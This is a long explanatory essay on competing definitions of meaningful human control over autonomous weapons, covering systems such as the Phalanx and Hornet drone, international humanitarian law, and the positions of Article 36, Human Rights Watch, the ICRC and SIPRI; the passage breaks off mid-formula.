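# Competing definitions of meaningful human control over weapons

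## What does "meaningful human control" refer to, and why does it need defining?

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase that diplomats, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers most often use for the role people should keep when weapons select and attack targets by themselves. Few of them think people should have no role, but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. Some writers say a person must judge each attack shortly before it happens. Others would accept a well-tested weapon that a commander sends into a suitable area and then leaves alone.

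### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense used nearly the same wording in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the definition.

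According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such a weapon uses sensors to measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar reflections. It compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. As the ICRC points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon's "critical functions" are selecting and attacking targets. A missile that only steers itself, or that homes in on a target a person has picked, falls outside the definition. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, though the US directive does not cover them.

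The usual example of an existing system is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects ships from missiles and fast aircraft. It went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, then assess whether the target has been destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of firing. Human supervisors can usually interrupt guns of this kind.

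The Hornet is a newer weapon, a loitering munition, which is a drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the strike. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes it, and Ukraine uses it against Russian supply routes. *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* (Forces News) describes how the drone searches an assigned zone with a camera while its onboard software compares vehicles with a stored database. In one video, the label on a vehicle changes from "Unknown" to "Veh Arm" (vehicle armour), and the drone strikes. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine used that many in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

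A person may still have chosen the target in most of the strikes. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) described a different arrangement, in which the software shows an operator the types of target it has detected and the operator picks one. The same drone can apparently work either way.

Russia has comparable weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself, as Long War Journal reported in *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In July 2026 an autonomous Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine. Experts believed they were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. When the debate about control began in 2013, it was mostly about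 weapons that did not yet exist.

### From design to review

People can exercise control at several points in a weapon's life. Engineers first choose the sensors, write the target profile and decide whether anyone can call the weapon back. Testers then try to find out how it behaves outside the laboratory. The Department of Defense requires them to run realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, look for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings, and test again whenever the software changes. Lawyers also review the design, because states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In the ICRC's view, states must repeat the review if machine learning later alters how the weapon selects targets.

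Planning begins once there is a military aim. A commander decides what to attack, which weapon to use, and where and for how long it may operate, based on who and what else is likely to be there. At activation, an operator switches on the Phalanx or launches the Hornet, and the weapon can then strike without further human action. Engagement is the moment when it applies force to a particular target. Afterwards, people review what happened, in anything from a damage assessment to a criminal investigation.

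The interval between activation and engagement varies a great deal. Shumlianskyi gives the Hornet drone a cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and a range, by Russian estimates, of 130 to 145 kilometres, so it flies for more than an hour before striking a target at the far end of its range. But its cameras acquire a target only at 300 to 500 metres on average, and it then dives at up to 200 kilometres an hour. That leaves a supervisor about five to eighteen seconds to see a mistake and stop it, if the radio link still works.

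Soldiers use "control" for a series of activities, from collecting intelligence and identifying a target to weighing the likely civilian harm and deciding to attack. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was early to ask, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), whether meaningful human control is equally necessary at every stage.

### In, on and out of the loop

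A popular shorthand sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person selects or approves each target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

The US directive contains roughly the same three arrangements under other names. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A "human-supervised autonomous" weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can end the engagement. The directive treats this second kind as a subclass of autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, observed in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that this puts "on the loop" in the same category as "out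 of the loop".

Even senior officers can get the rules wrong. In 2021 the general in charge of US Army Futures Command said he thought current policy required a human in the decision whenever a weapon would kill a person. The policy had no such requirement, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

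The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in relation to a machine, but not whether that role gives the person enough control. Someone in the loop who approves every proposal on the screen without understanding the reasons for it has little control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, has argued that pressing a fire button in this way is not human control in any substantive sense. Someone on the loop may have only five seconds to press a stop button. Yet a commander may know a good deal about what an out-of-the-loop weapon will do if it reacts only to the sonar signature of one type of submarine and operates for a few hours in waters where nothing similar sails.

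A weapon's label can also change during a flight. If jamming cuts the link to a Hornet whose operator was choosing the targets, what it does next depends on its design. The Department of Defense requires that its own semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, if they lose contact, not start selecting targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

### The legal terms

Most definitions of meaningful human control rely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Four IHL terms matter here, and Additional Protocol I is the main text for all of them.

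Article 49 defines an *attack* as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so the Phalanx carries out an attack when it shoots down a missile. Many duties in IHL apply to each attack, and an attack can include more than one strike. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on whether each strike by a weapon that can strike repeatedly is a separate attack, or the whole operation is a single attack that began at activation. Under a broader definition of an attack, a single human judgement has to cover more strikes.

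*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers qualifies only while it carries them. A truck on a supply road might well become a civilian object during a Hornet's hour in the air, but an incoming missile will not become one in the seconds before the Phalanx fires.

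*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Before the attack, somebody has to forecast both the harm and the advantage and compare them, even though they have no common unit.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Article 57 lists them, and it addresses several of them expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

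- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives;
- choose weapons and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack that they expect to be disproportionate;
- call off or pause an attack once it emerges that the target is no military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it;
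- where several objectives offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack causes the most argument over autonomous weapons, because a person can call off an attack only if they can see that something has changed and can still communicate with the weapon. Lawyers disagree about how much this duty requires of a weapon's designers.

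### Where the phrase came from

People discussed "human control" of weapons before anyone called it "meaningful". The 2012 US directive uses the term "human control" to define semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track and prioritise targets automatically, "provided that human control is retained over the decision to select individual targets" or specific groups of them. For both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon may therefore lack human control over target selection and still meet the policy.

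A British defence minister told the House of Lords in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had sounded less certain in a 2011 doctrine note. It thought that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

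Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to both statements. The organisation published it on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Article 36 announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). It argued that the minister's pledge of "human control" excluded almost nothing until the government said how much control it meant, because somebody sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It later explained that "meaningful" mainly showed that the necessary control still needed defining, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open.

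The phrase reached governments within months. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for the November 2013 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, and for the CCW's expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. UNIDIR reported that many states at the 2014 meeting welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, and that others wanted more work on it. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was still negotiating the wording on human control in 2026.

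UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people had begun to say "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", and printed the phrase with a blank after "over" for the reader to fill in. Some writers also used the phrase to define autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC) described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets *without* meaningful human control. By that definition, a fully autonomous weapon cannot be under meaningful human control. By the Department of Defense's definition it can, and a closely supervised Phalanx might be an example. Two people can therefore disagree about banning "autonomous weapons" even if they agree about every actual weapon.

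### Four questions

Those who have tried to define what the phrase requires work in different fields. Article 36 campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC, which works to protect people in armed conflict, reasons mainly from IHL and also wants new binding rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict, has examined the limits existing law places on these weapons. UNIDIR, an autonomous institute within the United Nations, has closely studied the people who operate them. Philosophers ask when a machine's behaviour still responds to human reasons and when someone can fairly be held responsible for it. Military lawyers start from commanders' existing duties, and defence analysts start from how armed forces choose and use weapons. Government delegates need wording that states with opposed interests will sign.

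Their definitions differ on four questions. The first is UNIDIR's question of what humans control, which could be the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. For example, a ship's captain who can switch off the Phalanx controls the weapon but does not choose which of two incoming missiles it fires at first.

Definitions of meaningful human control differ on when people must exercise it. Someone who thinks that good design and testing can supply much of the control will look at the engineers' work and the test results. Someone who places it at activation will ask what the commander could foresee at launch and how long that forecast would hold. If control belongs at engagement, a person has to be watching, with time to act.

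Another question is who must exercise control. The engineers who built the Hornet's database know which vehicles it confuses. The commander who allocated the zone knows why the road matters, and the launch crew may know neither. A definition can require one person to have all the relevant knowledge, or allow it to be divided among people in an organisation.

Last, what control requires depends on its purpose. The US directive aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, which a reliable enough machine in a predictable enough place can largely achieve. If the purpose is to comply with IHL, reliability still helps, but a person must also make the legal judgements. If it is to ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible for a death, that person must have understood what they were setting in motion. No improvement in accuracy would satisfy those who hold that a machine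 should never select a human being to kill.

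## What does Article 36 require for control to be meaningful?

Article 36's fullest account of meaningful human control is an April 2016 background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a CCW expert meeting. Article 36 started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as control. If both are right, people must have more than token control, and Article 36 calls a sufficient amount "meaningful".

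Few people would reject either premise, so the premises resolve few disputes. They rule out a weapon that nobody controls and an operator who approves whatever the screen shows. Most of the weapons that governments argue about are less clear-cut, such as a drone whose crew understands both the drone and the area they send it into fairly well. Moyes turned to the law to address these cases.

### Why the unit is an individual attack

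IHL binds people, but diplomats often ask whether an autonomous weapon could "follow the law", a question that Moyes thought led them to treat machines as legal agents. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the rule of distinction. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

Moyes then combined several provisions of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack are humans with duties that include judging its proportionality and calling it off when required. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object's status depends on the circumstances at the time, so nobody can settle it permanently in advance.

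Article 36 concluded from these rules that a person must make a legal judgement about an attack on a particular objective in the circumstances at the time, and must have enough control to act on that judgement. A machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, and it may not set its own military objectives. Programming the judgement into the weapon beforehand would not satisfy the rules, because they require a decision case by case. These requirements apply however capable the machine is, even if it could tell soldiers from civilians better than any soldier can.

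How much this requires in practice depends on how many strikes count as one attack. Moyes gave the example of a weapon that strikes individual fighting vehicles within a group. If the group is in a limited area that the commander knows about, a single judgement might reasonably cover all the vehicles. The more widely the vehicles are scattered, the less the commander knows about the surroundings of each one, and at some point a single judgement stops being reasonable. Moyes did not think the law identifies that point.

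Article 36 mainly fears that autonomy will stretch the concept of an attack from the tactical level, where units fight, to the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns and wars. If a commander could release weapons across a region for a week and call it one attack, a single legal judgement would cover everything the weapons did. The operation might look acceptable as a whole but include many strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Moyes argued that national weapon reviews would not prevent this, because reviewers would apply the same stretched terms.

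Moyes and Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, wrote a companion paper for the same meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They placed control at the lowest level at which the law requires human judgement, which they took to be the tactical level. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not, by doing so, control the attacks within it.

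The weak point in Moyes's argument is that Articles 51, 52 and 57 require people to judge attacks but do not specify how large an attack may be. A government that regards an hour-long drone patrol as one attack can accept everything Moyes drew from those articles and still think that one judgement at launch is enough. Article 36 partly concedes this. It says that existing law implies some boundaries on what a machine may do alone, though not very narrow ones, and is not a sufficient basis for managing these weapons, so its requirement is partly a reading of the law and partly a proposal to add to it.

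### The four elements

Article 36 lists four elements through which people exercise control. They concern the technology, the user's information, the timing of human judgement and action, and accountability.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds in expected ways, seldom fails, causes no serious harm when it does fail, and works in a way its actual users can understand. Engineers are mainly responsible for meeting these demands. Roff and Moyes added that users should be able to question a system about its goals and the reasons for its actions, and that designers should build the interface for the person who will use it in practice rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

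The second element, accurate information, is the most demanding for the user. They need to know what the attack is meant to achieve and what it must avoid. They also need to know which objects fit the target profile, whether or not anyone intends to hit them, and what the warhead does, since a large explosive that throws fragments widely endangers more people than a single narrow projectile. Finally, they need to know about the location, including which civilians are there. Many people and machines may supply this information, but Article 36 insists that a single informed judgement must take all of it into account.

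In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Moyes wrote that a commander need not know the sensor values that make up a weapon's target profile, but must know what will trigger the weapon in practice. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, which includes children, animals and vehicles as well as enemy soldiers. A weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines will attack civilian cars. If testers tried it only on armoured vehicles and then told commanders that it targets armoured vehicles, the commanders would be badly misinformed.

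Timely judgement and action means that a person decides to activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still current. For a weapon that operates for a long time, Article 36 says that some ability to intervene "may be necessary", but it does not ask for constant supervision. Roff and Moyes were more permissive. They wrote that another system or process, rather than a human, could intervene after activation, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds, which are too short for a person to act in, to days.

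Accountability applies first to the person who decided on the attack, and then to those who built and maintained the weapon or supplied the information. Roff and Moyes thought accountability also makes people more careful in advance, because they expect to face consequences. They mention Roff's suggestion that advanced autonomous weapons might for now resemble the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who failed to train the animal properly could be guilty of dereliction of duty, even though the handler did not choose what the animal did.

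Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the elements into questions for the officials who review new weapons. These include what else falls within the target profile, what the weapon can report back, and whether a commander can switch it off or change its limits once it is operating. Officials should also review a drone again if a separate computer takes over control of its fire from a person. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

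### Why area and time matter

The 2016 paper claims that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation necessarily mean less control. The reasoning is that a commander controls a weapon by predicting what it will do, and can predict this only by knowing what it will encounter. A larger area contains more that the commander does not know about. Over a longer period, people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change. The claim does not rank environments of different complexity, so a commander may still understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

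Suppose a weapon can strike once and cannot distinguish an army truck from a civilian one. If its search area contains one army truck and nine civilian trucks, and it picks one at random, it has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the army truck. If the commander enlarges the area to include ten more civilian trucks, the chance falls to one in twenty. Moyes made the same point without numbers in 2019, and added that each further strike is another opportunity for a mistake.

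Article 36 measures the area and time in which the weapon is searching for targets, which can be much less than the aircraft's range and endurance. If a Hornet flies for an hour to reach its zone and then searches for ten minutes, its search time is ten minutes. But the commander's information is by then more than an hour old, so Moyes separately requires the legal judgement to be close enough in time to the search to remain relevant. Forces can also control the surroundings directly. CCW rules already require armies to fence and monitor certain minefields to keep civilians out. Moyes suggested that similar measures could apply to other weapons, though he worried that this shifts the burden of staying away onto civilians.

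I find the basic argument convincing for a weapon that nobody can observe after launch, and the ICRC wants similar limits on area and time. But "necessarily" is too strong if someone is watching. An operator with a good video link may know more about a road after an hour of flight than at take-off, and may be able to wait until civilian traffic has passed. Article 36's provision for intervention allows for this, so the claim holds only if supervision stays the same as area and time increase.

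### Proposals for a treaty

Article 36 later turned its elements into proposed rules. It wants a treaty to cover every system that applies force on the basis of sensor data without a person evaluating the data or setting the time and place. The treaty would ban some of these systems and impose duties on users of the rest. Article 36 (2024) listed three duties in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. Users must sufficiently understand the system, including what would trigger it. They must sufficiently evaluate the context in which they will use it. They must also limit its duration and area enough to apply existing law meaningfully. The treaty would ban any system that nobody can use while meeting these duties.

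Accountability is not one of the three duties. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a set of comments from early 2025, described it as something that meaningful human control ensures. This seems to me an improvement on the 2016 list, because punishing a commander in court afterwards does not increase the control the commander had at the time.

Article 36 has also changed its position on machine learning. In November 2019, Article 36 (2019) gave two examples of systems that might be too complex to allow. One was a system whose target profile was machine-learned, so that commanders did not know which characteristics would actually trigger it. By 2024, Article 36 thought that states would have to evaluate a machine-learned profile of, say, an enemy tank case by case. The Hornet's vehicle recognition, if it is machine-learned, could therefore be unacceptable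 under the 2019 position but acceptable under the 2024 one. The other 2019 example was a system whose target profile changes after activation without a commander's approval. Moyes objects that such a weapon would carry out the attack with a different profile from the one it had when the commander made a legal judgement about it.

Moyes was wary of the idea of a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. IHL requires attackers to presume that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but such a weapon would in effect require civilians to look civilian to a sensor. It might also encourage commanders to attack in places they know little about. Moyes suggested that commanders should ignore the feature when estimating civilian harm. He was less concerned about a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line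 of fire, because few such situations can arise around a ship.

Missile defences would stay legal under the 2024 proposals because they fire at weapons, and their users can know what triggers them and control where and for how long they operate. The Phalanx would therefore be allowed even though nobody makes a legal judgement about each incoming missile, so "control over individual attacks" evidently does not mean control over each shot.

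In 2026 Article 36 returned to the role of the person who presses the fire button. Its *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* called on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for recommending targets until there are international rules. In such cases a person formally decides to attack, so the weapon need not be autonomous. Article 36 is concerned that the number of attacks rises while people do little to evaluate them.

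### Weapons that target people

Article 36 also wants to ban all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, partly because of concerns about control. Whether someone is a combatant can change, sensors cannot reliably detect it, and a weapon might not recognise that a soldier is surrendering or wounded. Moyes acknowledged that a commander could deal with part of this problem by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. That would not answer the moral objection that the weapon reduces a person to a few data points and kills them because those data match a target profile. This objection applies to soldiers as much as to civilians.

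Article 36 has explained that the ban does not cover systems that target vehicles or buildings, even with people inside, and that other rules would deal with those. A Hornet that recognises a truck and kills the driver therefore falls outside the ban. The distinction may make no difference to the driver, but Article 36 objects to the way the weapon selects a target, and it compares the distinction to the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The comparison is fair, but the ban would not cover much of what these drones do in Ukraine. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stressed that such a ban would not be enough without other rules.

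### Where the campaigners differ

Like Article 36, Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued in their memorandum for the April 2016 meeting that people should control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, and that control of the overall operation is not enough. Their reasons differed from Article 36's in relying heavily on human qualities: empathy, the emotional weight of killing, and the ability to read a stranger's tone of voice or body language. Some of these arguments would be weaker if machines became good enough at reading people, but that would not weaken Moyes's legal argument or the two groups' claim that a machine cannot comprehend the value of the life it takes.

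Human Rights Watch and IHRC also seem to have imagined a person more directly involved in the strike than Article 36 did. They wrote that a commander or operator could face direct liability because that person would choose when the weapon fires on targets. Under Article 36's elements, someone can set limits and activate a weapon without choosing when it fires. Human Rights Watch and IHRC called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while Article 36 emphasised a duty to maintain control, together with a ban on using systems that lack it.

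By 2019 the two approaches had largely merged. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), adopted Article 36's broad scope, citing Moyes, and combined bans with duties. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard prepared the text. The Campaign sorted control into three groups of components:

| Group | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
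| Decision-making | The operator understands the surroundings and the system, and has enough time to deliberate |
| Technological | The system is predictable and reliable, passes on relevant information, and lets a person intervene after activation |
| Operational | Limits on the delay between legal assessment and force, on duration, on area and on types of target |

Most of the Campaign's list reorganises Article 36's elements. Accountability is missing because the Campaign treats it as a reason for requiring control. The Campaign's demand for time to deliberate is more explicit than anything in Moyes's list. The Campaign said that no component is sufficient by itself and left open which of them a treaty should make compulsory. A weapon might therefore satisfy most of the list but lack, for instance, any means of intervention, and a government could not tell from the list whether that matters.

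In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion set of questions and answers from February 2020, Docherty wrote that merely switching a weapon on would not be enough. But the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions and allow a human override. An incoming missile leaves little time to deliberate, so if the Phalanx meets the standard, most of the deliberation must come before activation. That is closer to Article 36's view than to the picture of a commander choosing each moment to fire.

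The Campaign took longer to settle its position on weapons that target people. In November 2019 it wrote that a treaty "could" prohibit them. Three months later, Docherty's paper included the ban in the proposal. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), which the Campaign published under its shortened name, Stop Killer Robots, listed the ban first among the prohibitions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, the ban should apply "even when used with human control". In 2016 Human Rights Watch and IHRC had argued that meaningful human control protects the dignity of civilians and soldiers alike. The Campaign now thinks that a weapon can violate human dignity even under such control, so it no longer considers control enough to make a weapon acceptable.

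The remaining difference between Article 36 and Human Rights Watch is mostly one of emphasis. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked governments to restore a clause dropped from the GGE's draft that required effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, arguing that those qualities make control meaningful. An earlier draft still had such language, and Article 36's first complaint about it was that it did not clearly require users to understand the system. Neither organisation made its whole list a condition for starting talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called that September's text watered down but a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

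### Is "meaningful" too vague?

The most common complaint about the phrase is that nobody has defined "meaningful". Article 36 calls the term a placeholder in the 2017 paper, and it still replies that any other adjective would leave governments with the same work to do.

That is a good answer to anyone who proposes a different adjective, including the United States, whose phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise. But it is slightly at odds with Article 36's own preference for "meaningful". Moyes favoured the word partly because it is general, while "appropriate" depends on the context. The 2017 paper noted that "sufficient" suggests a minimum and that "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity. If these associations influence how governments read a treaty, the choice of adjective matters a little.

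The reply is less useful to a government that wants to know what it would be agreeing to. Docherty answers that law often uses such terms. Commanders can be criminally liable for forces under their "effective command and control", and courts have gradually clarified what phrases like this mean. In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not gained effective control of the Nicaraguan contras by financing, training and supplying them. To be legally responsible for their violations, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. Courts can therefore make a vague standard usable. But the court had a particular dispute and a record of events to work from, whereas an engineer or weapon reviewer needs an answer before anyone has used the weapon.

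Article 36 has a separate test of sufficiency for each of its four elements, and it says openly that its framework draws no clear line between enough control and too little. Roff and Moyes regarded the line as a political choice. The 2024 proposals still use the word "sufficiently" to set how well users must understand, evaluate and limit. Only the prohibitions in Article 36's position are definite, such as the one on changing a target profile during use, and a government could apply those without agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

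In 2019, Moyes considered numerical limits, at least on the number and scale of strikes in one attack, but thought any figure would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary. Governments have accepted an arbitrary figure before. Human Rights Watch and IHRC cite a 1907 Hague convention on naval mines that required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The rule worked because it covered one type of weapon in one environment. An hour would be far too long for a drone searching a busy road, and possibly too short for a weapon that responds only to one class of submarine.

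## How do the ICRC and SIPRI define human control?

Article 36 began with the legal judgement that a person must make about an attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) began with the fact that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, which makes that judgement difficult. SIPRI and the ICRC published the report jointly, but its conclusions are the authors' own and not official policy.

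The user therefore knows what type of target the weapon will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where. Users of other weapons know what they are aiming at, although those weapons can also miss or cause unexpected damage.

Even a weapon with fixed rules is unpredictable in this sense. It reacts the same way to the same sensor readings, but nobody knows in advance which readings it will get. If its software uses machine learning, the user may also not know how the weapon will react to those readings.

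For Boulanin and colleagues, the main purpose of human control is to reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it. They set two conditions for the user of a weapon:

- The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, which takes an understanding of both the weapon and the environment.
- The user must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in a specific attack, which takes effective influence over how the weapon functions.

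Predictability is therefore not enough, because a weapon could behave exactly as its engineers expect without anyone having judged whether a particular attack should take place.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. They took this reasoning from a 1982 survey by a society of military lawyers, whose members felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. The user therefore needs to be reasonably certain, when activating the weapon, of everything it might do before it stops operating.

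### Three kinds of control measure

People can limit the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it operates, and the number and size of its munitions. Some of these limits are part of the design, and the user sets others before a mission, such as a list of hospitals and schools that the weapon must not strike. A fail-safe mechanism can make the weapon return, shut down or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

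People can also control the environment where a weapon is used. Navies and air forces declare exclusion zones and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away, and armies put up fences and signs. This works best where few civilians go anyway. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from landmines, and that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They also doubt that anyone could reliably clear a populated area for an autonomous weapon.

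The remaining kind of measure is human–machine interaction, in which a person supervises the weapon and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off. To do this, the person needs a communication link, a view of the target and its surroundings, and enough time. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if a weapon officially leaves the choice of target to an operator who only rubber-stamps the machine's proposals, it is an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. That could apply to the Hornet when its software offers an operator a list of vehicles to choose from.

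Tightening one kind of measure can compensate for loosening another. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a ship facing many incoming missiles. The crew doesn't have time to assess each missile, so supervision provides little control, and they need stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. They might let it fire only at objects that approach at the speed of a missile, activate it only while they expect an attack, and warn civilian aircraft to keep away. The crew can then be reasonably certain that the weapon will hit missiles, even though they can't say which one it will hit first.

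A bridge needs the opposite combination of controls because it is a military objective only at certain times, such as when enemy troops are about to cross, and no target profile can capture that. Someone therefore has to keep watching the bridge while the weapon is active. If the enemy might jam the link to the weapon, the planners cannot count on supervision and have to rely more on narrow targets and a fail-safe mechanism.

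It is unclear how much extra restriction makes up for a given loss of supervision. At a SIPRI and ICRC workshop in June 2019, experts worked through fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of measures seemed likely to suit them all. Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to require all three kinds of measure. They judge a combination by whether it leaves the user reasonably certain about the effects. The ship's crew can probably pass this test. The test is much less helpful for a drone above a road with occasional civilian traffic, where two conscientious commanders could disagree about how much certainty is reasonable.

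### What law, ethics and military operations each demand

Boulanin and colleagues give legal, ethical and operational reasons for human control, and these do not all demand the same amount of it.

The legal argument is that international humanitarian law requires judgements that a weapon cannot make by applying a target profile. A calculation may inform a proportionality judgement but cannot replace it. Circumstances may also change after someone has activated the weapon. For example, a house may stop being a military objective when soldiers leave it.

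Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better technology could solve these problems. Some thought that the more sophisticated a weapon became, the less control its user would need. Others thought that IHL requires people to make such judgements, whatever the weapon can do. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum in practice, but this agreement may not last, because the first group saw the measures only as a way to make up for technical shortcomings. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments.

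The ethical demands depend on whether one cares mainly about results or about how people decide to use force. If results matter most, people should have as much control as is needed to reduce harm, which may be little in some situations. If the decision itself matters, someone must be able to give reasons for it, answer for it, and show mercy even when the law does not require it. A weapon that fires whenever its sensor data match a target profile removes this freedom to show mercy, unless a supervisor has time to stop it. Taken strictly, this view requires a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues recognise that this would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack missiles, drones and other military objects with nobody inside.

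Armed forces have their own reasons to want control, since they need weapons that serve the commander's plan and do not kill their own troops. A force with only these concerns might release a drone over a town where it has no soldiers, but the law would forbid this if the drone could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Military needs can also favour less control, because an autonomous weapon reacts faster than a person and keeps working when the enemy jams its communications link.

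These reasons can conflict over how many people should be in control. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

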